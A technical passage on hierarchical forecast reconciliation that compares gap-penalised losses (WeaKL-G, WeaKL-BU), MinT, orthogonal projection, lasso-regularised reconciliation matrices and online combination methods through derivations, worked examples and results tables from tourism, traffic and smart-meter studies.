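In WeaKL-G, $\Phi_t\theta$ holds the forecasts of all the series. Let $\Pi_b$ be the matrix that picks out the bottom-level forecasts, so that $S\Pi_b\Phi_t\theta$ is the bottom-up forecast of every level, and write $K = S\Pi_b - I$. The risk is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left\lVert \Phi_{t_j}\theta - Y_{t_j}\right\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left\lVert \Gamma K\Phi_{t_j}\theta\right\rVert^2 + \lVert M\theta\rVert^2 .$$

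The diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ sets the penalty weight for each series. Its entries for the bottom level have no effect, because the corresponding rows of $K$ are zero. With one total and two parts, $K$ has only one nonzero row, and the penalty is $\gamma^2$ times the average squared gap, where $\gamma$ is the total's entry in $\Gamma$.

The penalty contains no observations, so it changes only the matrix that multiplies $\theta$ when the gradient is set to zero. The minimiser is

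$$\hat\theta = \left(\sum_j \Phi_{t_j}^\top\left(I + K^\top\Gamma^\top\Gamma K\right)\Phi_{t_j} + nM^\top M\right)^{-1}\sum_j \Phi_{t_j}^\top Y_{t_j} .$$

This formula is correct as printed. It uses more coefficients than WeaKL-BU. With 24 lags per series, the tourism data need 9,960 coefficients instead of 7,296, and solving the equations takes about 2.5 times as long.

Here are the forecasts for the next period in the small example, when the model for each series uses only that series' previous value:

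| Loss | First part | Second part | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regressions | 6.00 | 8.75 | 15.88 | 1.13 |
| WeaKL-BU, equal weights | 6.50 | 9.06 | 15.56 | 0 |
| WeaKL-G, γ = 1 | 6.32 | 9.06 | 15.54 | 0.16 |
| WeaKL-G, γ → ∞ | 6.85 | 8.56 | 15.40 | 0 |

At $\gamma = 1$ the penalty removes most of the gap. The gap shrinks to zero as $\gamma \to \infty$, but the result differs from WeaKL-BU. As with the three autoregressive load models earlier, the forecasts add up throughout the sample only if all three slopes are equal, so the slopes converge to a common value of 1.71.

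The gap penalty can also be written as a way of weighting errors. Because the data add up, $KY_t = 0$, so the gap between the forecasts equals the gap between their errors, and the two squared terms combine into

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\left(\Phi_{t_j}\theta - Y_{t_j}\right)^\top\left(I + K^\top\Gamma^\top\Gamma K\right)\left(\Phi_{t_j}\theta - Y_{t_j}\right) .$$

This weighting penalises errors that do not add up. If every model were correct given the same information, the errors would add up exactly, as the data do, and a very large $\Gamma$ would be best. When each model uses only its own series' past, the models are based on different information, so their errors need not add up and a moderate $\Gamma$ may give better forecasts.

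Neural networks can use either loss. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Coherent Emergency Department Forecasting* penalises gaps between the predictions for different levels, as WeaKL-G does. In *Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation for Urban Rail Transit Demand Prediction under Operational Disruptions* (2026), forecasts from a joint model with a penalty on such gaps were about 30% less incoherent than the separately trained base forecasts, but no more accurate.

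### When counting the errors of sums helps

WeaKL-BU learns from no data that a bottom-up forecaster lacks. The observed totals are sums of the observed parts, $Y_t = SY_{b,t}$, so the squared-error term equals

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\left(\Phi_{t_j}\theta - Y_{b,t_j}\right)^\top W\left(\Phi_{t_j}\theta - Y_{b,t_j}\right), \qquad W = S^\top\Lambda^2 S .$$

Adding the totals to the loss only changes how the errors of the bottom-level series are weighted against each other.

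Suppose that the bottom-level models are correct and that their noise is independent over time, with covariance matrix $\Omega$ at any given time. Generalised least squares, which uses the weights $W = \Omega^{-1}$, then has the smallest variance of any linear unbiased estimator. WeaKL-BU should therefore reduce the variance when $S^\top\Lambda^2S$ resembles $\Omega^{-1}$.

With two parts, weight 1 on each part's squared error and weight $\lambda$ on the total's, the matrix is

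$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\lambda & \lambda \\ \lambda & 1+\lambda \end{pmatrix} .$$

Suppose that the features of the two parts have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other. In a large sample, adding the total to the loss then replaces the noise $e_1$ in the equations for the first part by $e_1 + ke_2$, where $k = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. If both noises have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of each estimated coefficient is proportional to

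$$1 + 2k\rho + k^2 .$$

Fitting each part alone gives 1, so the total helps only if $k < -2\rho$. This requires the two noises to be negatively correlated.

At $\lambda = 1$, which weights all three series equally, the results are:

| Correlation of the noises | Separate fits | WeaKL-BU, equal weights | Generalised least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

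Equal weights are ideal at a correlation of −0.5. At 0.5 they increase the variance by 75%, whereas generalised least squares could reduce it by 25%. The forecast of the total also gets worse, because under these assumptions its estimation error is the sum of the two parts' errors. So even a forecaster who needs only the total can do better by leaving the total's error out of the loss.

Negative correlation is plausible when the parts compete, for instance when tourists who choose one state stay away from another, and positive correlation is plausible when they share shocks, as when an unusually cold day raises electricity demand in the north and the south. A simple check is whether the total's residual variance is smaller than the sum of the parts' residual variances, which happens exactly when the covariance is negative.

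Doumèche recommends giving more weight to series that the features predict precisely. That rule can mislead a forecaster who compares a total with each part separately. For example, if the noises in two parts each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.1, the noise in the total has variance 2.2. Even if that seems precise for a series of its size, putting any weight on the total increases the estimation variance in this setting.

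A diagonal $\Lambda$ cannot account for positive correlation, because it makes every entry of $S^\top\Lambda^2S$ zero or positive, whereas two positively correlated series need a negative off-diagonal weight. In a large hierarchy, equal weights also amount to a particular assumption about the errors. If $\Lambda$ is the identity, each off-diagonal entry of $W$ is the number of totals that two bottom-level series share. In the tourism data, the diagonal entries are all 5, and the off-diagonal entry is 4 for two purposes of travel in the same region and 1 for series in different states, which share only the national total.

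A forecaster could drop the totals from the loss and use the full weight matrix $W = \Omega^{-1}$. But for 304 series, $\Omega$ has 46,360 distinct entries, far more than 216 months of data can determine without strong assumptions. $\Lambda$ has far fewer weights to tune, which may compensate for its restricted form.

None of this matters if all the bottom-level series have the same predictors, as Pollock also proves in *Seemingly Unrelated Regressions*.

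When the bottom-level models are wrong, including the totals in the loss can help for another reason. No coefficients then fit every series well, and the weights determine which errors the fit reduces. In the small example, fitting each part alone leaves a squared training error of 7.00 for the parts and 1.00 for the total. WeaKL-BU with equal weights raises the parts' error to 7.19 and lowers the total's to 0.31. This fit is better for a forecaster who cares about the total, if the improvement also holds on new data. Most real forecasting models are wrong to some extent, so validation error is a better guide to the weights than the covariance matrix alone.

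### A simulation with two series

Doumèche tests WeaKL-BU in the simulation mentioned earlier, in which each of two series depends on its own 20 features:

$$Y_1 = \langle X_1, \theta_1\rangle + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y_2 = \langle X_2, \theta_2\rangle - \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 .$$

The noise $\varepsilon_1$ enters the two series with opposite signs and cancels in their sum, leaving only $\varepsilon_2$. The standard deviation of $\varepsilon_1$ is 1, while that of $\varepsilon_2$, $\sigma_2$, varies from 0 to 1, so the total is never noisier than either part.

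The simulation used 1,000 runs for each value of $\sigma_2$, with 80 training points and 20 test points per run. Every run drew new coefficients, features and noise from normal distributions, independently across observations. The hierarchical error is the sum of the mean squared errors for $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and their total.

The simulation compares four methods. Bottom-up fits each part by least squares and adds the forecasts. Two reconciliation methods also regress the total on all 40 features, then adjust the three forecasts, one by orthogonal projection and the other by MinT. WeaKL-BU minimises the squared errors of the two parts plus $\lambda = 1/\sigma_2^2$ times the squared error of their sum.

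All three hierarchical methods beat bottom-up on every error measure. WeaKL-BU performed best at every value of $\sigma_2$, with reported gains over bottom-up of 10% to 50%.

The choice of $\lambda$ explains much of this. The inverse noise covariance and the weight matrix of WeaKL-BU are

$$\Omega^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\lambda & \lambda \\ \lambda & \lambda \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\lambda & \lambda \\ \lambda & 1+\lambda \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2} .$$

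They differ only in the last entry. The first series has noise $\varepsilon_1$ and the total has independent noise $\varepsilon_2$. Generalised least squares therefore adds their squared errors, each divided by its variance, and leaves out the second series' error. WeaKL-BU also includes that error, which does little harm when $\lambda$ is large.

The formula for two parts extends to unequal noise variances. In large samples it gives the following variances for each coefficient, multiplied by the number of observations:

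| $\sigma_2$ | Coefficients of | Separate fits | WeaKL-BU | Generalised least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First series | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Second series | 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | First series | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Second series | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

With 20 features and 80 observations, these variances imply that WeaKL-BU reduces the hierarchical error by about 11% at $\sigma_2 = 1$ and 24% at $\sigma_2 = 0.5$. Generalised least squares would reduce it by about 14% and 25%. The simulation did not include generalised least squares as a benchmark, so it does not show that a hierarchical loss has any advantage over this much older method. In practice the forecaster would have to estimate $\Omega$, but with two series $\Omega$ has only three distinct entries.

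At $\sigma_2 = 0$ the expected errors can be calculated exactly. The sum has no noise, so 80 observations determine all 40 coefficients. WeaKL-BU then has a hierarchical error of 2, all of it unavoidable noise in the two parts, compared with 3.36 for bottom-up. WeaKL-BU reduces the three errors together by 40%, the error of each part by 25% and the error of the total by 100%. A single range of percentages is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which error it refers to.

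The comparison with reconciliation also favours WeaKL-BU in two ways. First, its weight uses the true value of $\sigma_2$, which a forecaster would not know, although Doumèche points out that cross-validation could choose $\lambda$. Second, MinT has to estimate its covariance matrix from errors on the training data, which are smaller than errors on new data. The total's regression has 40 coefficients for 80 observations, so its training errors have on average half the variance of the noise, while its errors on new data have about twice the variance of the noise. For the parts, the figures are 0.75 and 1.34 times. MinT therefore underestimates the total's errors more than the parts' and gives the total's forecast too much weight.

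WeaKL-BU has a real structural advantage too. Doumèche attributes its success to the fact that it re-estimates the coefficients, whereas reconciliation only combines finished forecasts. The formula for orthogonal projection makes this concrete. It adds a third of the gap to the first part, which gives

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\hat Y_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\hat Y_3 - \hat Y_2\right) .$$

The regressions for the total and the second part estimate $\theta_2$ separately, and their estimates differ. The adjusted forecast of $Y_1$ therefore depends on $X_2$, even though $X_2$ has no effect on $Y_1$. This dependence is due entirely to estimation noise. In WeaKL-BU, the forecast of $Y_1$ uses only $X_1$.

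A second run had 38 features per series, so the total's regression had 76 coefficients for 80 observations. That regression still has a unique solution, but by the earlier formula for new feature values, its estimation error is about 25 times the noise variance. The parts' regressions, with 38 coefficients each, have an estimation error of only 0.93 times their noise variance. WeaKL-BU again did best, which shows that it performs well when the total's regression has almost as many coefficients as observations. Doumèche presents the run as evidence about the over-parameterised case, but in that case the total's regression has more coefficients than observations and the two reconciliation methods cannot be computed.

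Past the limit, WeaKL-BU would still have a unique solution with up to 80 features per series, because each part contributes 80 observations of its own. The simulation did not test its accuracy in that range.

### The gap penalty as a likelihood

Like other penalties, the gap penalty has a Bayesian counterpart. Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, define $d_t$ as the sum of the fitted values at one level minus the sum at a lower level. They multiply the likelihood of the data by a normal density for these gaps,

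$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto N(d;\, 0,\, \sigma_{\text{coh}}^2 I_T)\; p(y \mid \theta)\; p(\theta) ,$$

where $T$ is the number of time points and the forecaster fixes $\sigma_{\text{coh}}$ in advance. If the errors are normal with a common variance $\sigma^2$, maximising this expression is the same as minimising

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\lVert \hat y_t - y_t\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_{\text{coh}}^2}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t d_t^2 - \frac{2\sigma^2}{T}\log p(\theta) .$$

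The first two terms are those of WeaKL-G with one gap, and $\gamma^2 = \sigma^2/\sigma_{\text{coh}}^2$. The penalty weight is easier to choose in this form because $\sigma_{\text{coh}}$ is in the units of the series. A planner who can tolerate gaps of up to about 30 units might set $\sigma_{\text{coh}}$ to 10, though the data can still lead to larger gaps in the fitted values.

Mixed estimation treats a relation as a single noisy observation, so its weight in the average loss shrinks as data accumulate. Here the forecaster adds one artificial observation of a zero gap for every time point, which keeps the weight constant. These artificial observations contain no new data but still narrow the posterior distribution, so the forecast intervals may become too narrow.

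The model also includes a shared prior that pulls the parameters of related series towards each other, and it lets the forecaster raise the likelihood of an important series to a power above 1, which acts like a large entry in $\Lambda$.

Nugteren and colleagues first tried a deliberately misspecified version of the model on a simulated three-level hierarchy, with a training window of 50 observations. The tighter of two penalties reduced the average gap between the top and bottom levels from 1.74 to 0.18. Accuracy hardly changed, with the root mean squared error falling from 5.84 to 5.81 at the bottom level and rising from 12.61 to 12.85 at the top.

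The penalty did more for accuracy when they added independent measurement noise to every series, so that the recorded data no longer summed exactly. The penalty then reduced the overall scaled error from 0.70 to 0.68, slightly below the 0.69 and 0.70 of the two MinT versions. This makes sense because the additive relation still holds for the underlying values, so it adds information that the noisy records lack.

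They also forecast Australian tourism 1 to 12 months ahead, using exponential smoothing and rolling windows of eight years. These are the results for the national and regional levels:

| Model | Average gap, nation and regions | National error (RMSE) | Regional error (RMSE) | National coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 321 | 1,817 | 41.1 | 94.7% |
| Shared prior | 286 | 1,806 | 40.8 | 94.3% |
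| Shared prior, softer penalty | 119 | 1,861 | 40.7 | 90.8% |
| Shared prior, tighter penalty | 68 | 1,884 | 40.7 | 90.6% |
| As above, more weight on the nation | 235 | 1,764 | 40.7 | 90.0% |
| Shared prior, then MinT | 0 | 1,782 | 40.9 | 79.5% |

In this experiment, the tighter penalty removed about three quarters of the gap but made the national forecast 4% worse. The extra weight on the national series gave the best national forecast but brought back most of the gap. The penalty also reduced the coverage of the national intervals, as expected from the artificial observations, though much less than MinT did.

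The gaps in the table probably understate the incoherence within the hierarchy, because both the penalty and the reported gaps compare sums over entire levels. A forecast that is too high for one state relative to its zones can therefore offset a forecast that is too low for another. WeaKL-G avoids this by penalising the gap at each total separately.

With still tighter penalties, the sampling algorithm did not converge. Nugteren and colleagues conclude that the model has no solution that is much more coherent, and suggest using such failures to detect a misspecified model. But exponential smoothing is exactly coherent when the series share smoothing parameters and their starting values add up. This solution corresponds to the common slope in the limit of WeaKL-G. It may fit the data badly, which would support their diagnosis. The failure could also be numerical, because a very tight penalty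 concentrates the posterior in a thin region that is hard to sample. Even with the tighter penalty in the table, each training window took up to four hours, compared with under two without a penalty.

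## Learning the adjustment after the forecasts are made

Reconciliation adjusts the forecasts without changing the models, whereas WeaKL-BU and WeaKL-G change the models' coefficients. A forecaster can derive the adjustment from the covariance of the forecast errors or learn it by regression. Learning it by regression adds a second round of empirical risk minimisation.

### One matrix for all linear methods

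Let $\hat y$ hold the base forecasts of $m$ bottom-level series and $k$ totals. Linear reconciliation computes

$$\tilde y = SG\hat y .$$

The matrix $G$, with $m$ rows and $m+k$ columns, turns the base forecasts into new bottom-level forecasts. The summing matrix $S$ then adds these up, so the result is coherent whatever $G$ is. Nugteren and colleagues point out that bottom-up and top-down forecasts also have this form. For bottom-up forecasts, $G$ copies the bottom-level forecasts and gives the forecasts of totals zero weight, while for top-down forecasts it divides the grand-total forecast in fixed proportions.

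Orthogonal projection moves the base forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, which gives $G = (S^\top S)^{-1}S^\top$. With one total and two parts,

$$G = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

For the forecasts 105, 60 and 36, this gives 63 and 39 for the parts and so 102 for the total, as restricted least squares did.

MinT uses the covariance matrix $W$ of the base forecast errors:

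$$G = (S^\top W^{-1}S)^{-1}S^\top W^{-1} .$$

If the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variances, this is the orthogonal projection.

Both matrices satisfy $GS = I$, so they leave coherent forecasts unchanged. The condition also preserves unbiasedness. If the base forecasts are unbiased, their mean is $S\,\mathbb{E}b$, where $b$ holds the future bottom-level values, and the reconciled forecasts have the same mean because $SGS\,\mathbb{E}b = S\,\mathbb{E}b$. Top-down forecasting violates the condition. With proportions of 0.6 and 0.4, it turns the coherent forecasts 100, 50 and 50 into 100, 60 and 40.

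Under $GS = I$, the adjustment can depend only on the gaps between the forecasts of the totals and the sums of their parts. If $R$ has one row per total, so that $R\hat y$ lists the gaps, MinT becomes

$$\tilde y = \hat y - WR^\top(RWR^\top)^{-1}R\hat y .$$

This is the restricted least-squares formula with $W$ in place of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. It requires inverting only a $k \times k$ matrix, which greatly reduces computation when a few totals aggregate thousands of bottom-level series.

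### Safe every time, or best on average

Orthogonal projection does not raise the total squared error in any realisation. MinT has the lowest expected squared error among all methods with $GS = I$, provided that the base forecasts are unbiased and $W$ is correct, but it can still do worse than the base forecasts on a particular day.

Wickramasuriya traces the confusion between the two to the original argument for MinT, which showed that its forecasts are always at least as good as the base forecasts. That holds only if the error is weighted by $W^{-1}$.

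Suppose the forecast errors are uncorrelated, with variance 4 for the total and 1 for each part. The last column of this table uses the earlier example, where the true values are 100, 60 and 40 and the base forecasts are 100, 63 and 40.

| Forecasts | Expected total squared error | Squared error in this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6 | 9 |
| Orthogonal projection | 4 | 6 |
| MinT | 3 | 10.5 |

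MinT's advantage depends on how accurate the covariance matrix is. If the forecaster uses the variances above but the true variances are 1 for the total and 4 for each part, MinT raises the expected error from 9 to 9.5, while orthogonal projection lowers it to 6.

Orthogonal projection never increases the overall squared error and reduces it on average, but it can increase the error for an individual series, even on average. In Wickramasuriya's test on Australian tourism by purpose of travel, it reduced the overall squared error by 0.5% but increased the error for the small category "other" by 21%. MinT with the correct $W$ would not increase the error for any series on average.

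The MinT formula requires less knowledge of $W$ than it appears to. Part of every forecast error is future noise that no model could predict, and this noise satisfies the same aggregation constraints as the data. Wickramasuriya proves that this noise cancels from the formula, leaving only the covariance of the base forecasts' departures from the true conditional means. Orthogonal projection can therefore be optimal even when the forecast errors have very different variances, as long as these departures are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

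Li and colleagues note that, in practice, forecasters estimate $W$ from errors on the training data. For forecasts several steps ahead, they usually assume $W$ is a multiple of the one-step matrix, and the multiple cancels from the formula. When there are more series than observations, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so forecasters often shrink its off-diagonal entries towards zero.

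Recent work tries to make the method less sensitive to this estimate. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation* (2025) starts from the problem that the forecaster cannot observe the relevant errors when choosing $G$. *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (2026) modifies MinT with M-estimation, a family of methods that can limit the influence of outliers.

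### Learning the matrix by regression

MinT assumes that the base forecasts are unbiased and requires the reconciled ones to be unbiased too. Ben Taieb and Koo (2019), in *Regularized Regression for Hierarchical Forecasting Without Unbiasedness Conditions*, drop both conditions. They start from the expected squared error, which splits into squared bias and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y - SG\hat y\rVert^2 = \lVert SG(\mathbb{E}y - \mathbb{E}\hat y) + (S - SGS)\,\mathbb{E}b\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Var}(y - SG\hat y) .$$

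The first bias term comes from the base forecasts and the second from violating $GS = I$. MinT assumes the first is zero and forces the second to zero, so only the variance remains. Ben Taieb and Koo print the difference $\mathbb{E}y - \mathbb{E}\hat y$ with the opposite sign, which hides that the two biases can cancel.

If every base forecast is 10% too high, the forecasts are coherent on average, so no $G$ with $GS = I$ can remove the bias. An unrestricted $G$ can remove it by dividing the bottom-level forecasts by 1.1.

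The condition can increase the error even when the forecasts are right on average. Suppose each series follows a zero-mean first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5 and noise variance 1, and each forecast repeats the last observed value. These forecasts are coherent, so orthogonal projection and MinT leave them unchanged, with a mean squared error of 1.33 in each series. Halving the forecasts reduces this error to 1, the lowest possible value.

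To learn such corrections, Ben Taieb and Koo make base forecasts for $N$ periods that they did not use to fit the models, and choose the $G$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N(m+k)}\sum_t\lVert y_t - SG\hat y_t\rVert^2 .$$

Let the rows of $\hat Y$ hold the base forecasts for these periods and the rows of $B$ the observed bottom-level values. If $\hat Y^\top\hat Y$ is invertible, the minimiser is

$$\hat G = B^\top\hat Y(\hat Y^\top\hat Y)^{-1} .$$

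This is a separate least-squares regression of each bottom-level series on the base forecasts of all the series. The summing matrix drops out of the formula because every regression has the same predictors, so including the totals' errors in the loss does not change the estimates.

The regression has $m(m+k)$ coefficients. Requiring $GS = I$ would leave only $mk$ of them free, one for each pair of a bottom-level series and a gap. For the 415 tourism series, this would reduce the count from 126,160 to 33,744. MinT derives all $mk$ free entries from $W$ instead of estimating them separately.

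As the base models approach the true conditional means, their forecasts become nearly coherent, so the columns of $\hat Y$ become nearly linearly dependent and many different matrices $G$ fit almost equally well. When $\hat Y^\top\hat Y$ has no inverse, Ben Taieb and Koo use a generalised inverse to select one solution.

### A penalty towards bottom-up forecasts

To reduce the variance, they add a lasso penalty that draws $G$ towards the bottom-up matrix $G_{\text{BU}}$:

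$$\frac{1}{N(m+k)}\sum_t\lVert y_t - SG\hat y_t\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\left|G_{ij} - (G_{\text{BU}})_{ij}\right| .$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the unrestricted regression, and a large enough $\lambda$ gives bottom-up forecasts. For values in between, many entries of $G$ equal those of $G_{\text{BU}}$ exactly. An ordinary lasso would instead shrink the entries of $G$ towards zero, making forecasts of positive quantities too low. Ben Taieb and Koo also prove that $G_{\text{BU}}$ has the fewest nonzero entries of all matrices with $GS = I$. If the base forecasts were the true conditional means, every such matrix would give the same forecasts, and bottom-up would be the simplest choice.

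Ben Taieb and Koo simulate a small hierarchy with 4 bottom-level series and 3 totals, and a large one with 100 and 26. The bottom-level series follow correlated autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) processes. They fit the base models to 400 observations, learn $G$ from the next 200 and test on another 200. They use two sets of base forecasts, one from ARIMA models, which include the true process, and one from exponential smoothing, which is misspecified here. The table shows one-step squared errors summed over all series and averaged over 100 simulated hierarchies, with the large hierarchy's errors in hundreds.

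| Method | Small, ARIMA | Small, smoothing | Large, ARIMA | Large, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 39.32 | 43.64 | 11.03 | 12.21 |
| Bottom-up | 39.11 | 43.59 | 10.87 | 12.16 |
| MinT, sample covariance | 40.97 | 44.90 | 12.13 | 13.04 |
| MinT with shrinkage | 39.15 | 43.61 | 10.85 | 12.16 |
| Regression, no penalty | 40.23 | 41.26 | 18.41 | 22.01 |
| Regression, lasso towards bottom-up | 39.29 | 40.76 | 10.88 | 11.69 |

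In the small hierarchy with misspecified models, dropping the unbiasedness condition reduces the error by 5% relative to MinT with shrinkage, even without a penalty. Adding a lasso penalty increases the reduction to 6.5%. As in the example of repeated values, this is probably because exponential smoothing projects the latest level forward, while these series return to their means. MinT cannot correct this, and its error is almost the same as that of the base forecasts.

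In the large hierarchy, each bottom-level regression has 126 coefficients to estimate from only 200 observations. Without a penalty, the error is 81% higher than MinT's when the models are misspecified and 70% higher when they are correct. With the lasso, the error is practically equal to MinT's when the models are correct and 4% lower when they are misspecified, so the lasso preserves part of the benefit of dropping unbiasedness in the misspecified case.

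Results on real data are less favourable. Ben Taieb and Koo built hierarchies from the daily occupancy of 200 San Francisco car lanes and the daily views of 150 Wikipedia pages. Their tables omit the unpenalised regression and MinT with the sample covariance because both forecast very poorly.

| Method | Traffic, ARIMA | Traffic, smoothing | Wikipedia, ARIMA | Wikipedia, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
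| Base forecasts | 34.47 | 36.97 | 70.98 | 74.01 |
| Bottom-up | 32.85 | 32.95 | 69.71 | 72.43 |
| MinT with shrinkage | 32.67 | 33.10 | 69.31 | 72.78 |
| Regression, lasso towards bottom-up | 31.24 | 36.68 | 69.61 | 72.95 |

The lasso regression is 4% better than MinT on traffic with ARIMA forecasts but 11% worse with exponential smoothing. On Wikipedia, the differences are small compared with the standard errors of about 0.65. The poor traffic result with exponential smoothing must come largely from the choice of $\lambda$, since a heavy penalty would have reproduced the bottom-up error of 32.95. The training, validation and test periods were each only about four months long, so the relation between forecasts and outcomes may have changed from one to the next.

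### More data or fewer coefficients

Wickramasuriya studies nearly the same regression under the name MinT-U, where U stands for "unconstrained". If the forecaster knew all the expectations involved, MinT-U would have the lowest mean squared error, followed by MinT, orthogonal projection and the base forecasts. MinT-U ranks ahead of MinT by definition, because it minimises the same expected error without the condition $GS = I$. The ordering also holds for each individual series, except that orthogonal projection can be worse than the base forecast for some series.

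The estimated version needs enough data to achieve this. In a simulated hierarchy of 43 series with positively correlated noise, Wickramasuriya compared the methods' one-step errors with those of the base forecasts:

| Training observations | MinT with shrinkage | Estimated MinT-U |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −17% | +9% |
| 300 | −19% | −25% |
| 500 | −23% | −31% |

With 100 observations, estimated MinT-U reduced the error on the training data by 87.5%, but its forecasts of new data were worse than the base forecasts. When some of the noise correlations were negative, it slightly outperformed MinT with 100 observations, and with 500 it reduced the error by 61%, compared with 38% for MinT.

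Relaxing $GS = I$ explains only part of the large gains at 500 observations. Each bottom-level series in this simulation depends on the past of other series, but its base model uses only that series' own past. A regression on all the base forecasts brings in some of the missing information. MinT also does this, but only through the gaps between the aggregate forecasts and the sums of the bottom-level forecasts.

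On the tourism data, with an initial training set of 120 months, estimated MinT-U reduced the error by 6.4% when travel was divided into four purposes. When it was divided into seven states and territories, the method raised the error by 5.9% and made the forecast of every series worse. Wickramasuriya suggests that this was due to the positive correlations between the states and the number of coefficients. The regression estimates 56 weights, whereas imposing $GS = I$ would leave 7. MinT with shrinkage reduced the error by 3.0% for the purposes of travel and 0.9% for the states and territories, and simple bottom-up forecasts reduced it by 6.0% and 2.0%.

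### Adjusting only some of the forecasts

MinT usually changes every bottom-level forecast, even when only a few gaps need closing. In *Regularization in Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting* (2017), Ben Taieb, Yu and colleagues consider 5,701 British households with smart meters and 147 totals above them. They think a gap in one regional forecast should not change the forecast for every household.

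Their method penalises the adjustments themselves. Let $\theta$ hold the changes to the bottom-level forecasts, $g$ the gaps in the base forecasts, and $A$ the rows of $S$ that compute the totals. If the errors of the totals and the bottom-level series are uncorrelated, with covariance matrices $W_a$ and $W_b$, MinT minimises

$$(g - A\theta)^\top W_a^{-1}(g - A\theta) + \theta^\top W_b^{-1}\theta .$$

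The first term keeps the new sums close to the base forecasts of the totals, and the second works like a ridge penalty on the adjustments. Ben Taieb and colleagues add a further penalty that includes a lasso term, which makes some adjustments exactly zero. They penalise an adjustment less if MinT would make it large, and they forbid negative forecasts of demand. The method is MinT with non-negative forecasts if the extra penalty is removed, and it gives bottom-up forecasts if the penalty is heavy enough.

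If the earlier forecasts of 105, 60 and 36 have error variances of 1, 1 and 0.25, MinT raises the parts by 4 and 1. With a pure lasso penalty of $12\,(|\theta_1|/4 + |\theta_2|/1)$, whose denominators are the MinT adjustments, the first part rises by 3.75 and the second stays at 36. The total becomes 99.75, so the forecasts still add up.

In the experiment, Ben Taieb and colleagues forecast half-hourly demand one day ahead and tuned the penalty separately for each half-hour. Bottom-up forecasts of the totals did worst at the morning and evening peaks, when the gaps were largest, and the method made almost as many adjustments as MinT at those times. At night it left most household forecasts unchanged and was more accurate than MinT for the totals. At other times the two were about equally accurate, so the main benefit was fewer unnecessary changes.

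Both lasso methods shrink towards bottom-up forecasts. Ben Taieb and Koo estimate one matrix $G$ from past forecasts and can correct a persistent bias. The sparse adjustments instead respond to incoherence in the current forecasts, so they leave base forecasts that are too high but coherent unchanged.

### Learning while forecasting

A fixed $G$ becomes outdated if the relation between the series changes. In *Online Hierarchical Forecasting for Power Consumption Data*, Brégère and Huard (2020) update the weights as new observations arrive. At each time step, they collect the base forecasts of all the series in a vector $x_t$. For each series, an algorithm then combines all these forecasts with weights learned from past errors. Finally, an orthogonal projection makes the combined forecasts coherent.

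They measure performance by regret, the difference between the method's cumulative squared error and that of a fixed matrix of weights $U$ whose forecasts are always coherent:

$$R_T(U) = \sum_{t=1}^T\lVert y_t - \tilde y_t\rVert^2 - \sum_{t=1}^T\lVert y_t - U^\top x_t\rVert^2 .$$

The proof of their bound has two steps. The observed values are coherent, so by Pythagoras' theorem the projection cannot increase the squared error at any time step. The regret is therefore at most the sum of the regrets of the separate algorithms before projection, for which bounds already existed. For a sequential form of ridge regression with $d$ series, this gives

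$$R_T(U) \le \lambda\lVert U\rVert^2 + d^2C^2\ln\left(1 + \frac{C^2T}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $C$ bounds the absolute values of the observations and base forecasts. Two other algorithms have bounds that grow roughly like $\sqrt T$. In each case the average regret per time step goes to zero, so in the long run the method does at least about as well as the best fixed coherent combination. The result requires no probability model, and here the safety of orthogonal projection in every realisation is essential. MinT's average guarantee would not be enough.

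The bound is very loose for a test of realistic length. In one of Brégère and Huard's comparisons, with 129 series and 4,416 half-hours, it allows an average regret many times the variance of the standardised loads. Evidence on whether the method works over a few months therefore has to come from the experiment.

The data cover 1,545 British households, grouped by region and by 16 patterns of consumption. With additive models as base forecasters and the best of the three algorithms, the results were:

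| Forecasts | Squared error, all series | Squared error, total load |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 455.5 | 205.8 |
| Projection only | 450.7 | 200.8 |
| Combination only | 397.9 | 172.0 |
| Combination, then projection | 396.0 | 170.3 |

This experiment separates the effect of the constraint from that of the added information. Combining the forecasts added information from other series and reduced the overall error by 13%. Imposing the constraint reduced it by 1% on its own and by 0.5% after the combination. With random forests as base models, projection alone reduced the error by 5%, probably because their forecasts violated the constraint more.

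The small effect of the final projection is unsurprising because every series has the same predictors. If the ridge algorithm shrank all the weights towards zero, its forecasts would add up automatically. Brégère and Huard instead shrink each combined forecast towards the base forecast for that series, and the base forecasts do not add up.

When households were grouped at random instead of by the 16 consumption patterns, the error for the total load was 178.8, still 13% below that of the base forecast. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging many forecasts of related quantities rather than from the choice of groups.

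### What reconciliation cannot repair

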